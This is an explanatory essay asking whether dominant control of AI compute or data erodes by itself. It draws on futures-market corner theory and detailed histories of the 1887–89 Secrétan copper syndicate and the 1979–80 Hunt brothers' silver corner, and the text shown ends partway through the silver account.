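# Whether dominant control of AI compute or data is self-limiting

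## How a market corner works and why it tends to undo itself

A trader corners a market by controlling enough of the available supply of a good or security to dictate its price to those who must buy. Traders have tried this with wheat, cotton, copper, silver, railway shares and pork ribs. Some made a great deal of money, but others were ruined because the high price drew out unexpected supply, lenders wanted their money back, or they could not sell their holdings without crashing the price they had raised.

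A dominant position is self-limiting when its growth strengthens the forces that shrink it. Market corners are often self-limiting. It is much less clear whether the same is true of a firm that has gathered a large share of the world's AI chips, computing capacity or data. If dominance over AI resources breaks up by itself, governments have less reason to act against it.

Antitrust lawyers have argued over a general version of this question for decades. Easterbrook (1984), in *The Limits of Antitrust*, called monopoly "self-destructive" because monopoly prices eventually attract new sellers. He reasoned that if a court wrongly tolerates a harmful practice, the error fades with time, but if it wrongly condemns a useful one, the benefits may be lost for good. The Cato Institute (2020) published a restatement of this argument. Easterbrook also granted that the long run "may be a long time coming",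 with losses to society in the meantime, and he thought the main purpose of antitrust was to make it come sooner. The speed of the correction therefore matters as much as whether it happens, since a dominant position in AI that takes ten years to erode could do most of its good or harm in the first three.

### The vocabulary of corners and of compute

Most commodity corners use futures contracts, which are promises to deliver or accept a fixed quantity of something on a later date. A trader who has promised to accept delivery is "long", and one who has promised to deliver is "short". Selling short means selling something borrowed or not yet owned, in the hope of buying it back more cheaply. If the goods become scarce before the shorts have bought them, the shorts must pay a high price to keep their promises, which traders call a squeeze. The glossary of the CFTC, the US futures regulator,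 describes an extreme form of corner in which someone holds contracts for more of a commodity than is available for delivery. Traders must also post margin, which is cash or collateral against a position, and add to it when the price moves against them. Getting out of a large position, called unwinding, moves the price against the holder.

In AI, the basic good is compute, or computing capacity, which is measured in chips, in power or in the work the chips can do. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips that do the repetitive arithmetic of AI much faster than ordinary processors. Each accelerator needs fast memory chips close by to supply it with numbers. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle) are the largest owners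 of data centres. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Unlike hardware, data is non-rival, meaning one party can use it without leaving less for others.

### Where a cornerer's power comes from

Owning a lot of something does not by itself let the owner set its price. *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* (Pirrong, 2017) explains the power of a trader with a large long position in terms of the options the shorts have as a contract expires. They can deliver the goods or buy back their contracts, and they will choose whichever is cheaper. The cost of delivery therefore caps what they will pay the long to get out of their contracts.

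That ceiling rises as the long demands more bushels, because a futures contract specifies where the goods must be delivered. Wheat in Kansas City does not satisfy a contract for wheat in Chicago until somebody ships it. The more the long demands, the further the shorts have to look and the more they must pay to bid the goods away from people who were going to use them. This rising cost is the source of the long's power. If every extra bushel cost the same to deliver, the long would gain nothing by demanding more. The need to deliver in a particular place can also send goods both ways along the same route. During the American cotton corners of 1903 and 1909–10, English spinners shipped cotton from Liverpool to the United States, and it went straight back when the corner ended. In 1989, when the trading firm Ferruzzi squeezed the soybean market, barges were bringing beans up the Illinois River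 to Chicago while elevators there loaded other beans for the trip down.

Distance is not the only obstacle. Silver is cheap to ship, yet Pirrong reports a successful corner in 1998, because London could not assay silver fast enough to make more of it deliverable. A corner's success depends on how quickly people can turn goods of the wrong kind, or in the wrong place, into deliverable ones. For AI hardware, that requires building factories and power supplies, which usually takes far longer than moving goods by barge.

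### Six limits on a corner

New supply has probably ruined more corners than anything else. A high price brings in extra output, scrap, and goods from unusual sources, and the holder has to buy all of it to keep the price up. This happened to the French syndicate that tried to hold up the copper price from 1887, as the scrap-trade body ISRI (1993) recounted. It also happened in Joseph Leiter's wheat corner of 1898 and BP's corner of the propane market in 2004. According to Pirrong, Leiter and BP both misjudged how much supply their asking price would attract.

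Cornerers know that new supply can break a corner, and they sometimes manage to block it. In May 1976 the longs in a potato contract leased every railcar on the Bangor and Aroostook Railroad, the line on which the shorts had to deliver. The shorts had potatoes but could not deliver them, so they defaulted. A holder who controls the bottleneck as well as the goods has much less to fear from new supply.

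Demand falls at the same time. Buyers postpone purchases, use less, or switch to a substitute, and the holder has to absorb every unit they give up. A price spike of a few weeks may not change their habits, but if the price stays high for years, they have time to redesign their products, and some of that demand may never come back.

The holder usually borrows some of the money for all this buying. The hoard earns nothing, but interest, storage and insurance cost money every day. While the price rises, the collateral gains value and lenders willingly lend more. When the price slips, the lender asks for more margin, the holder sells some of the hoard to raise it, and the sale pushes the price down further. Other traders can exploit this. Pirrong describes a model by Brunnermeier and Pedersen in which a trader sells heavily to push the price down until an overstretched holder has to sell out,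 then buys back at the lower price.

Arbitrage, in the broad sense of trading against a price one thinks is wrong, works partly through anticipation. If sellers see someone building a corner, they will charge the corner price in advance. The holder then pays that price for every contract but recovers it on only some of them, so he loses money. Pirrong therefore considers stealth necessary to a corner. Stealth is not so hard in a busy market. Ferruzzi built a position of five times the deliverable supply while accounting for less than one per cent of trading in the July contract. Selling short once the corner is under way is a less reliable defence. *Large Investors, Price Manipulation, and Limits to Arbitrage* (Allen, Litov and Mei, 2004) found that a rich opponent makes it extremely risky, and *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) surveys the wider costs that stop traders from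 correcting prices.

A cornerer also has to sell what he bought. Jarrow (1992), in *Market Manipulation, Bubbles, Corners, and Short Squeezes*, defines a large trader as any investor whose trades change prices, and such a trader can never sell a whole position at the quoted price. A cornerer does even worse because his own buying, which held the price up, has stopped, and the goods that the high price attracted are still there. Traders call selling these goods "burying the corpse". When the July 1989 soybean contract expired, the gap between prices in New Orleans and Chicago moved by 50 cents a bushel. A cornerer can reduce the loss by agreeing fixed-price sales beforehand or by keeping the goods to squeeze the next contract, but he loses money overall unless his gain on the contracts exceeds his loss on the goods.

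Finally, exchanges and governments can intervene. An exchange can cap positions or accept other grades of the good for delivery, and the authorities can prosecute. Allen and colleagues attribute failed corners either to an influx of new shares or to government action, and they count the Hunt brothers' silver corner of 1980 among the failures. But intervention is unreliable. Pirrong documented 124 corners and squeezes in the United States between 1867 and 1921, and for most of that time the Chicago Board of Trade repeatedly voted down rules against them. Federal law has prohibited corners since 1922, but enforcement has been patchy.

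Counting intervention as a reason not to intervene is also somewhat circular. If a corner collapsed because an exchange changed its rules, it did not collapse by itself, so the case for leaving dominant AI firms alone has to rest on the other five limits.

### A hoard in numbers

Suppose that at a price *p*, suppliers bring 100 + 3(*p* − 10) units to market each period and buyers take 100 − 2(*p* − 10). At a price of 10 both quantities are 100, so 10 is the normal price. If a trader holds the price at 20, suppliers bring 130 units and buyers take only 80. To keep the price there, he has to buy the other 50 every period. Of these, 30 are extra supply and 20 are units that buyers no longer want. After two periods he owns 100 units and has spent 2,000.

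To sell his stock, he must add to what suppliers already bring to market. If he sells 25 units a period, the price must fall to 5, where buyers want 25 more units than suppliers offer. Four periods of this return 500, a quarter of what he paid. If he sold one unit a period instead, he would get 9.80 for each, but after a hundred periods he would still have only 980, about half of what he paid, before storage and interest.

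On these numbers nobody would attempt a corner. The profit, when there is one, comes from people who have promised to deliver. Pirrong (2008), in *Squeeze Play*, models the last day of a futures contract with straight-line supply and demand of this sort. The long holds *x* contracts and names a price at which he will let the shorts out. They deliver *Q* units, stopping when the next one would cost more to deliver than the price he is asking, and buy back the remaining contracts. His revenue is:

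*Q* × *D*(*Q*) + (*x* − *Q*) × *S*(*Q*)

Here *S*(*Q*) is the cost of delivering the last unit, which is also the price he gets for his contracts. *D*(*Q*) is the price at which consumers will buy the delivered goods from him. A squeeze raises *S* and lowers *D*.

With the supply and demand above, the squeeze is profitable only for someone with more than 250 contracts, or two and a half times the market's normal turnover. If the only long holds 300 contracts, his best price is 13.33. At that price, the shorts deliver 110 units and buy back 190 contracts. He sells the 110 units at 5 each and finishes with 3,083, compared with 3,000 at the normal price. He gains 83, while the shorts pay an extra 1,000. Most of the difference goes to the owners of the goods that the shorts had to buy, and to consumers who bought them cheaply afterwards.

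If supply is twice as responsive as he believed, the shorts deliver 120 units at 13.33, consumers will take that many only at a price of zero, and his revenue falls to 2,400. He loses 600 instead of gaining 83. Pirrong gets a similar result when he assumes that the shorts know the cost of delivery and the long does not. The long sometimes asks too much and receives so many deliveries that he loses money.

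### The income-from-use test

If the earlier hoard of 100 units, which cost 2,000, is made up of machines that each earn their owner 8 a period for three periods and then wear out, it returns 2,400 without the owner having to sell any of them. He still makes a profit if the resale price falls to 5, or even to nothing.

A dominant holding therefore avoids the unwinding problem if the income from using the asset over its whole life exceeds the cost of buying and financing it. Otherwise, the owner depends on finding a buyer, as he would with a pile of copper. In this example, the owner has 400 to spare for financing. If he pays the 2,000 at the start and receives 800 at the end of each period, he breaks even at an interest rate of about 9.7 per cent a period.

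This profit is less secure than it looks. If a better model makes the machines worthless after two periods, they return only 1,600. New supply can also reduce the return, because the high price the owner paid encourages others to build machines, and their competition lowers what each machine earns. If that income goes 8, 6, 4 instead of staying at 8, the total is 1,800 and the purchase was a mistake. New supply therefore still affects an asset that earns income, but it does so later, through lower earnings, and by then the owner may have recovered most of the money.

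The example also assumes, awkwardly, that the machines normally sell for 10 even though each one earns 24 over its life. If everyone could earn 24 from a machine, buyers would have bid up the price long before anyone started hoarding. Either this owner can do something with the machines that others cannot, or the earnings come from a temporary shortage. In the AI cases, it matters a lot which is true.

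An owner who passes the test over the full three periods can still fail if his debts fall due sooner. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), the economist Minsky distinguished three relations between income and debt, hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance. A hedge borrower can pay both interest and principal out of income. A speculative borrower can pay the interest but has to replace old loans with new ones, and a Ponzi borrower cannot even pay the interest without borrowing more or selling assets. Somebody who hoards metal on credit is in the Ponzi position from the first day, because metal in a warehouse earns no income. The owner of the machines can repay a loan that runs for three periods. If it falls due after two, he has taken in 1,600 and owes at least 2,000, so his survival depends on whether a lender will renew the loan.

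### A trader's hoard, a producer's share and a user's equipment

People use "dominance" for positions that work quite differently. A trader who hoards a good profits only by reselling it, so all six limits apply. Delay also hurts the trader, because each period brings more goods to buy and more interest to pay.

A cornerer has to buy up the supply, wait for the price to rise and then sell off what he has accumulated. A dominant producer such as Nvidia sells chips all the time and earns the high price from the first sale. It also doesn't need stealth. As Pirrong points out, a firm ordinarily gets market power from an invention, a merger or a government favour, whereas a cornerer has to get it from the people he will use it against. New entrants, substitutes and regulators can still wear down a producer's share, which is the slow process Easterbrook had in mind, but the producer can meanwhile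 spend its profits on staying ahead.

Whether a user can sustain a stock of working equipment, such as the chips in a hyperscaler's data centres, depends on the income from using that equipment. Unlike silver, chips go out of date, so the owner must keep buying to keep its share. If it borrows to buy them, it again faces the financing limit, and if a lender forces a sale, it faces the unwinding problem too. A lab that reserves more chips or memory than it can install holds something close to a trader's hoard alongside its working equipment.

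Electricity is a useful comparison for compute because neither can be stored cheaply. Pirrong shows that a trader who holds only electricity contracts cannot carry out a classic corner, because he would have to resell the power on delivery in the same market where the shorts are buying, which would push the price down. A company that owns power stations can raise the price by keeping some of them idle, if its rivals' costs rise as they produce more. The ability to influence the price of compute would therefore have to come from controlling the machines or their parts, and an owner who leaves machines idle to raise the price gives up what they would have earned.

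## The Secrétan copper syndicate, 1887 to 1889

In 1887 Pierre-Eugène Secrétan ran the Société Industrielle et Commerciale des Métaux, the largest maker of copper products in Europe. The price of copper had been falling for years, even though demand was growing and stocks were low, and Secrétan thought it would soon recover. He decided to speed up the recovery by buying most of the world's new copper. The Comptoir d'Escompte, one of the biggest banks in France, gave the Société an initial credit of £2.5 million, and other banks and investors followed. Within 18 months, the syndicate gained control of about 80 per cent of the new supply, doubled the price and collapsed (Slade 2020, *Vertical Restraints Imposed by Buyers*).

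### The contracts with the mines

The price of copper on the London Metal Exchange rose from £39 a ton in October 1887, when the Société began buying, to £80 by December. The Société did nothing to hide its purchases. In late October the *Engineering and Mining Journal*, a trade paper, attributed the rise to the normal workings of the market. A week later it had traced the boom to Paris, and before Christmas it had named the participants.

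The mining companies therefore knew what their copper would sell for when it came time to sign Secrétan's contracts in January 1888. Eventually 37 of them signed for three years. The Société promised to buy each company's entire output, up to its 1887 capacity, and each company promised to sell to nobody else. Some contracts set a lower price and gave the mine a share of the profit, but Slade puts the effective price at about £70 a ton, 80 per cent more than copper had cost in October.

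At those prices the Société made £10 on every ton it sold at £80. A ton it couldn't sell would lose £30 if the price went back to £40, enough to cancel the profit on three others. So to break even it had to sell at least three quarters of the copper it took, and more to cover interest and storage.

### Too much copper

World mine output rose by about 15%, from 217,000 tons in 1886 to 250,000 in 1888. Some of the increase came from mines that had no contract with the Société. The Spectator's *The Drunkenness of Speculation*, published in March 1889, describes owners of small mines who had expected to close but stayed open, sold the stocks they had held back and strained to produce more. The mines under contract also raised their output. They had been working below capacity in 1887, so the maximum in their contracts left them room to expand, and the Société had to pay about £70 for every extra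 ton.

The supply of scrap nearly doubled. Shipyards across Europe sold their old copper sheathing, and The Spectator had heard that the ablest man in the syndicate admitted he had forgotten about old copper. Manufacturers used less copper and had little reason to keep any in reserve, since everybody knew how much the syndicate would eventually have to sell. The Société ended up storing the surplus for the whole industry.

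Secrétan tried to reduce the flow of copper by offering the mines new ten-year contracts at a higher price if they cut production by 20 to 25 per cent. Some signed, but most were happy with their existing terms and many doubted that the Société was sound, so the new contracts never took effect. It is hard to see what price would have satisfied both sides. If a mine's copper cost it £40 a ton, a figure The Spectator repeated, it made £30 a ton by selling at £70. To make the same total profit from a quarter less copper, it would have needed £80 a ton, the most the Société could get in London.

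The London Metal Exchange added to Secrétan's difficulties by changing its copper contract. The old contract accepted only Chilean copper, although Chile's share of the exchange's trade had fallen to an eighth, and such a thin market was easy to squeeze. On 1 August 1888 the exchange switched to a contract that accepted a range of approved brands, including copper made from scrap. Slade thinks this almost certainly hastened the syndicate's collapse.

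Delaney's *Futures Markets as Trustbusters* gives much of the credit to London traders who sold copper short for delivery in three months, betting that new supplies would arrive in time. The price first rose against them, peaking at £106 by Delaney's account, presumably during the brief spike that Slade places in mid-1888. But the new supplies would probably have arrived without the short sellers or the new contract, because the high price was reason enough to send them. The price also stayed near £80 for about seven months after the exchange changed its rules.

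### Slade's estimates

To work out how much each of these changes contributed, Slade took average elasticities from earlier economic studies of the copper market. An elasticity is the percentage change in a quantity for each 1 per cent change in price. Over one year, the averages are −0.4 for demand, 0.3 for mine output and 0.5 for old scrap. She assumed that the price doubled, that industrial production grew by 7 per cent a year, and that the contracts held 80 per cent of mine output at its old level. Doubling the price multiplies demand by 2 to the power of −0.4, or 0.76, and industrial growth raises this to 0.80.

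If world supply before the syndicate is 100, her results are as follows.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine output, with scrap from manufacturing | 95 | 100 | 106 |
| Old scrap | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Consumption | 100 | 80 | 78 |
| Added to stocks | 0 | 27 | 35 |

On these estimates, the fall in consumption hurt the syndicate more than the extra supply did. It accounts for about two thirds of the 62 units the syndicate holds after two years, while extra mine output accounts for 16 and old scrap for only 4.

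On the same figures, the scheme appears to have been losing money from the start. If everyone outside the syndicate sold all their copper in the first year, the Société could sell only 49 of the 76 units it took from its contracted mines, or 64 per cent, and it needed to sell three quarters.

Slade also simulated the first year without limits on output, and stocks grew by 48 units instead of 27. She concludes that the contracts kept the syndicate going. Her comparison shows that capping each mine's output was valuable, but not that promising to buy everything below the cap was a good idea, because the Société buys the surplus in both simulations.

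She warns against treating any of this as precise. Most of the elasticities come from the second half of the twentieth century, when mines used different technology and copper had different uses. By then buyers could also switch to aluminium, which was too expensive in the 1880s, so demand under the syndicate may have fallen less than she estimates. The model also takes the doubled price as given, so it cannot show how long the syndicate could have kept the price that high.

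Slade's 62 per cent can be checked against the actual hoard, which she puts at just under 80 per cent of a year's world output. She attributes the gap to the contracted mines' spare capacity. But contemporaries disagreed about how much copper there was. The Spectator wrote of 200,000 tons. Hautcoeur, Riva and White (2014), in *Floating a "Lifeboat"*, report 154,900 tons from a statement that the head of the Comptoir gave to the central bank in March 1889. That is 62 per cent of 1888 output, which matches her figure, but a match that close must be partly luck, since Slade's second year runs past the collapse.

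### Why the new mines came too late

In August 1888 the *Engineering and Mining Journal* estimated that reopening a dormant mine could take up to a year and that new investment would take at least two years. The owners of a new mine had to sink shafts, build works to process the ore and arrange transport before they could sell any copper. Owners who started in December 1887, when the price reached £80, would have had nothing to sell before December 1889, nine months after the syndicate fell.

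Existing mines could respond much faster. Slade explains that a mine is limited by the amount of ore it can process, so it can get more metal out of the same plant by choosing richer ore. Richer ore, spare capacity, reopened mines and scrap, together with the fall in demand, were enough to break the corner before most of the new mines had opened. Mine output would have kept rising if the price had held. The long-run elasticity of mine supply averages 1.2 in the studies she used, which means that a doubled price would eventually more than double mine output.

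### The bank run

The Société had done all this on credit. At the start of March 1889 it owed outside creditors about 225 million francs, six times its capital, and its copper was worth only 156 million at £40 a ton. Even at 4 per cent, roughly the rate France's central bank had charged that winter, interest on this debt would have come to 9 million francs a year.

The lenders did little to restrain the syndicate. In May 1888 the Banque de France offered the Société 52 million francs against 40,000 tons of copper, valuing the metal at 1,300 francs a ton. This was 65 per cent of the market price, but still well above £40, or about 1,000 francs. When some banks refused to renew their guarantees of the Société's loans late in 1888, the Comptoir took their place. Hautcoeur and colleagues blame conflicts of interest, since the Comptoir's president, its chairman and other board members were involved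 in the copper scheme and stood to gain personally. Shareholders also showed little alarm. The Société's shares peaked at 975 francs in September 1888 and were still near 900 at the end of the year, even though copper stocks were visibly growing.

The Comptoir had also guaranteed the Société's future purchases of 43,900 tons in 1889 and 52,700 tons in 1890, at about £70 a ton. At a market price of £40, these purchases would lose £2.9 million, or about 73 million francs. Hautcoeur and colleagues give a loss of 115.9 million francs, which is more than their own tonnages and prices imply. The first figure is nearly all of the bank's capital of 80 million francs, and the second exceeds it. Hautcoeur and colleagues also give three estimates of what the Comptoir lost on its existing loans and loan guarantees. On the lowest estimate, 29 million francs, the bank could have survived if the mines had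 released it from the future purchases. On the highest, 82 million francs, which came from the bank's liquidators, it was already insolvent without them.

The mines did not release it. At the end of February Alphonse de Rothschild, a banker who sat on the central bank's council, proposed telegraphing the American companies to ask for new terms. A cable of 7 March, printed in the Auckland Star as *Copper Syndicate*, reported that the syndicate was still arranging for American mines to stop deliveries so that demand could catch up.

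By then it was too late. On 5 March Russian investors had demanded their deposits back, and later that day the head of the Comptoir, Eugène Denfert-Rochereau, killed himself. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Banque de France agreed to lend the Comptoir 100 million francs on 8 March and another 40 million on 17 March. The loans protected the depositors, but both the Comptoir and the Société went into liquidation. The price of copper fell back to roughly where it had started.

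The syndicate collapsed because of its own purchases and debts, though the exchange's change of contract probably sped up the collapse. No government had set out to break the corner. The French courts did not convict Secrétan of monopolising a necessary article and paying fictitious dividends until May 1890, when The Spectator reported a sentence of six months.

### Selling the stocks

The syndicate kept the price high for less than a year and a half, but the market took three years to absorb its leftover copper. The bankers who inherited the copper began selling it quickly, until the largest American producers threatened to flood the market and push the price down further. The two sides then agreed on gradual sales. One plan, according to the Evening Post's *The Copper Ring and the Comptoir*, was for a new "copper bank" to buy the stock gradually at £45 a ton.

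Collusion in the copper market often seems to have long aftereffects. Rausser and Stuermer (2020), in *A Dynamic Analysis of Collusive Action*, studied the market from 1882 to 2016. They found that the effects of collusion fade but persist while the schemes unwind, and that during the unwinding the damage to output outweighs the damage from prices. However, their results combine different kinds of scheme. Slade (2021), in *Discussion of Collusive Action in the Copper Market*, points out that eight of their nine episodes were cartels, which usually consist of producers, and that Secrétan's was the only corner.

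### A buyer who cannot stop buying

Most commodity corners fail, but Slade thinks one can succeed if the cornerer has plenty of money, picks a thin market, keeps the scheme secret and fairly small, and knows when to get out. Secrétan had the money and a thin market, but he failed, which Slade attributes to the openness and size of his scheme.

The contracts also made it very hard for him to get out. The Spectator thought the speculators could at one point have sold their copper slightly above the old price and made perhaps £1 million on the £6 million they had invested. That may have been true in December 1887, but a month later the Société was promising to pay the mines about £70 a ton for three years. A speculator without such contracts could have stopped buying and lost money only on the copper he already held.

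Producers in a cartel can keep the price high by cutting their output, but they lose sales to outsiders when they do. The mines that sold to Secrétan's syndicate had no reason to cut output, since they earned the same high price for every ton up to the maximum and the Société bore the risk that the copper wouldn't sell. The syndicate's investors recovered some of their money through mining shares they had bought, but the mines did much better.

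A buyer who promises to take a supplier's future output at a fixed price therefore bears the loss if supply grows and the market price falls. If the contract price follows the market, or the buyer can cancel, much of the loss moves to the supplier, so the exact terms of memory chip contracts will matter. It also matters whether the buyer can use what it has ordered. The Société had factories, but they could not use most of the world's copper. A buyer that could use all of it would have had nothing to dump on the market, but it would still have paid £70 a ton while competitors who had waited paid £40.

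## The Hunt brothers and silver, 1979 to 1980

Secrétan ran out of money because he had promised to buy whatever the mines produced, whereas the Hunt brothers ran out ninety years later after buying silver that mostly existed already. Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, Texan sons of the oilman H. L. Hunt, began buying in the early 1970s, when silver cost about $2 an ounce. They expected inflation to reduce the value of bonds, and American law did not yet let them own gold, according to *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*, a timeline drawn from the economist Jeffrey Williams's book on the case. By 1974 they had about 50 million ounces. The price rose to $6.70, then fell back when Mexico sold 55 million ounces.

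In 1979 the Hunt brothers bought silver on a much larger scale. In July they set up a Bermuda company, International Metals Investment Co. (IMIC), with two Saudi partners. By the end of the year the brothers and IMIC had increased their holdings from 123 million to 195 million ounces, about half in bullion and half in futures. These figures come from *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a staff report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Silver rose from about $9 an ounce at the end of July to $34.45 on 31 December, and passed $50 on 17 January 1980. At that price the holdings were worth $9.8 billion on paper. Ten weeks later silver had fallen to $10.80 an ounce and the Hunts could not pay their debts.

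### Margin calls and falling collateral

Suppose a trader holds 1,000 silver contracts of 5,000 ounces each when the price is $35 an ounce. The silver is worth $175 million, but he has deposited only $30 million, because the exchanges required roughly $30,000 a contract at the end of 1979. His broker settles his gains and losses every day. He receives $5 million in cash, which he can withdraw and spend, for each dollar the price rises, and owes $5 million in cash at once for each dollar it falls, even though he has sold nothing.

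At the start of 1980, the Hunts and IMIC held about 19,350 silver contracts, so each dollar rise in the price per ounce brought them nearly $97 million. The brothers had received about $1.4 billion by then.

The Hunts needed that money later, because they started taking delivery of the silver. A trader who agreed to buy at $10 and takes delivery at $35 has received $25 an ounce as the price rose, but he must pay the full $35 on delivery. If he has already spent the $25, he has to borrow it.

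The Hunts borrowed against their bullion, which lost value at the same time as their futures. Suppose the trader also owns 4 million ounces of bullion, and a lender will advance 75 per cent of its value, the proportion the broker E.F. Hutton allowed Bunker Hunt. At $35 an ounce, he can borrow up to $105 million against the bullion. He has already borrowed $90 million, so he can borrow another $15 million, which looks like enough to cover a $3 fall in the price.

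In fact it covers a fall of less than $2. When silver falls to $34, he borrows $5 million to pay his broker. The bullion now supports a loan of only $102 million, so he can borrow another $7 million instead of $10 million. At $33 he needs another $5 million, which would take his loan to $100 million, but the bullion supports only $99 million.

Suppose he finds the missing $1 million somewhere else. If silver then falls to $32, he needs $5 million for the broker and $3 million for the lender. If he raises this $8 million by selling bullion, he must sell a million ounces, a quarter of what he owns, because most of the proceeds go towards repaying the loan.

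The Hunts' actual borrowing nearly tripled as the price fell. The SEC lists their silver loans on the day of the peak and on the day of the crash, in millions of dollars:

| Lender | 17 January 1980 | 27 March 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Bache (broker) | 43.7 | 235.5 |
| Swiss Bank Corporation | 150.0 | 200.0 |
| Merrill Lynch (broker) | 54.0 | 169.0 |
| ACLI (commodity firm) | 80.5 | 134.2 |
| Placid Oil (Hunt family trusts) | 0 | 110.0 |
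| First National Bank of Chicago | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| E.F. Hutton (broker) | 100.5 | 100.0 |
| Others | 83.5 | 369.2 |
| Total | 522.2 | 1,417.9 |

The Hunts' largest bill came from a deal they made near the top of the market. Philipp Brothers, a metals dealer owned by Engelhard Minerals, had sold about 12,000 silver futures contracts short to protect itself against a fall in the value of its silver stock. As the price rose, the stock gained what the contracts lost, but the firm had to meet margin calls in cash and feared it might need another $3 billion. In January it agreed to sell the Hunts 28.5 million ounces at about $36 an ounce, when the market price was between $38 and $49. As part of the deal, the Hunts gave it enough of their futures contracts to cancel nearly half of its short position.

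Like Secrétan, the Hunts had fixed the price of a purchase they would pay for later. The price looked low when they agreed to it, and they were to pay in instalments, including $434 million on 31 March. By 27 March they owed $702 million for the 19 million ounces still to come, which were then worth about $205 million.

### Coins, tableware and a queue at the refineries

People sold old coins, jewellery and the family silver because the price was high. The Silver Institute, an industry association, estimates that scrap yielded 152 million ounces of silver worldwide in 1978 and 302 million in 1980. Coins contributed 21 million ounces in 1978, 45 million in 1979 and 94 million in 1980. Reason's *Looking for a Silver Lining* gives much lower figures. Coins rose from 25.5 million ounces in 1979 to 55 million in 1980, and other salvage rose from 80.5 million to 121.5 million. In both sets of figures,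 the supply from coins roughly doubled between 1979 and 1980.

Strikes held down mine output, which was slightly lower in 1980 than in 1978, and the new production that the high price encouraged did not arrive until the mid-1980s. Manufacturers reacted faster. They had worked out ways to use less silver after an earlier price rise in 1973–74, but the methods weren't worth the cost until silver rose from around $5 an ounce to $15. Industrial use fell from 449 million ounces in 1978 to 362.5 million in 1980, although the 1980 recession accounts for some of the drop.

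According to the Silver Institute, the silver market went from a shortage of 54 million ounces in 1978 to a surplus of 207 million in 1980. Extra supply accounts for about 150 million ounces of the change and lower use for about 111 million. In Slade's estimates for copper, by contrast, the fall in consumption had a larger effect than the extra supply.

However, most of this came too late to explain the price fall in January. The surplus for all of 1979 was only 29 million ounces, and the Hunts and IMIC added about 46 million ounces of bullion to their holdings in the last five months of that year. Scrap also had to be melted, refined and cast into bars before short sellers could deliver it, and the refineries were overwhelmed. The Christian Science Monitor's *The play in silver eases, but it may not be over* (1980) reported a nine-month backlog in January. The charge for refining an ounce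 rose from 10 cents to $4, according to *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*. Refiners eventually stopped paying the full market price for scrap, which discouraged people from bringing in more. Deliverable bars were therefore scarce for a few months even though silver was plentiful, much as in the 1998 corner that Pirrong described.

### What the exchanges did

The Hunts traded mainly on Comex, a commodity exchange in New York, and on the Chicago Board of Trade. Comex raised its margin requirements several times in the autumn of 1979 and tried to persuade the largest holders to reduce their positions. On 7 January 1980 it imposed Silver Rule 7, which capped a trader's position at 500 contracts for any one delivery month and 2,000 in total but exempted hedgers, according to the investment site Safehaven.

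On 21 January Comex went further and banned all trades except those that closed an existing position. Chicago followed the next day with a similar rule for the nearest delivery months. Under such a liquidation-only rule, someone who owns contracts can sell them only to a short seller who wants to close a position, because no new buyers can enter. The spot price of silver, meaning the price for immediate delivery, fell by about $10 on 22 January and closed at $34. On 4 February Comex doubled the deposit on some positions as large as the Hunts' to $60,000 a contract, so holders of those positions had to find another $30 million for every 1,000 contracts.

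Herbert Hunt suspected that the board had acted out of self-interest. In testimony to Congress, reprinted in The New American's *W. Herbert Hunt on the Great Silver Swindle*, he cited a newspaper report that some members represented metal dealers or had sold silver short. He had some grounds for suspicion. Raymond Nessim, who had negotiated the sale to the Hunts for Philipp Brothers, sat on the board and voted for both the position limits and the liquidation-only rule. But on 21 January the Hunts still owed Philipp Brothers about $880 million, so a crash was dangerous for the firm too.

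The Hunts' business partners also supported the rules. *Minpeco, SA v. Hunt* (Lasker 1988), a ruling by a federal judge in New York, gives the voting record. Charles Mattey, who handled the brothers' account at Bache, voted for the position limits. David Johnston of Hutton, which had lent Bunker Hunt about $100 million against silver, voted for both rules. The position limits passed 18 to 0 with two abstentions, and the liquidation-only rule passed 10 to 0 with five abstentions.

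The CFTC investigated the accusations and reported in 1982 that it had found no evidence to prove a conflict of interest. In 1985 it published a much longer report, which concluded that the exchanges had acted within their discretion but criticised Comex for relying on persuasion for too long. Lasker drew on this report when he threw out a claim against Comex by short sellers, who accused the board of being too soft on the Hunts. His ruling therefore does not settle the Hunts' complaint that the board was too hard on them.

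One of those short sellers was Minpeco, a Peruvian mining company that bet in October and November 1979 that silver would fall. Silver did fall, from about $16 in late November to less than $11 four months later. But the price tripled in between, and Minpeco had to borrow to meet its own margin calls and close its positions. Arbitrage did little to stop the Hunts while the price was rising, because anyone who tried it too early needed enough cash to meet margin calls until January.

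### Who broke the corner?

The exchanges probably ended the rise. Silver lost $10 on the day after Comex shut out new buyers, which is unlikely to have been a coincidence. But the price then stayed between $31 and $38.50 for more than six weeks with the rule in force, still over three times its level the previous July. The second fall began on 10 March and took silver from $29.75 to $10.80 in 14 trading days.

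By then the Hunts were running out of lenders. Morgan Guaranty refused them in February, Barclays on 4 March and Deutsche Bank on 10 March. Barclays noted in an internal memorandum that selling so much silver after a default might push the price down so far that the collateral would no longer cover the loan. Several banks also mentioned a request from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to avoid speculative lending. The Fed later said that the request did not apply to loans to maintain existing positions, but it seems to have made refusing the Hunts easier.

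On 13 March IMIC told Merrill Lynch that it could not meet a margin call of about $45 million on time. Four days later the Hunts offered silver to Bache because they had no cash, and by 26 March they had stopped paying their brokers altogether. The brokers started selling the Hunts' positions on 27 March.

Another exchange rule had hidden the size of the Hunts' losses. Comex let most silver futures fall by no more than $1 a day, while the spot price could fall without limit. By 27 March the futures prices that brokers used to value the Hunts' accounts were, on average, $13.26 above the spot price. Accounts that had looked solvent turned out to be short of money when the brokers tried to sell.

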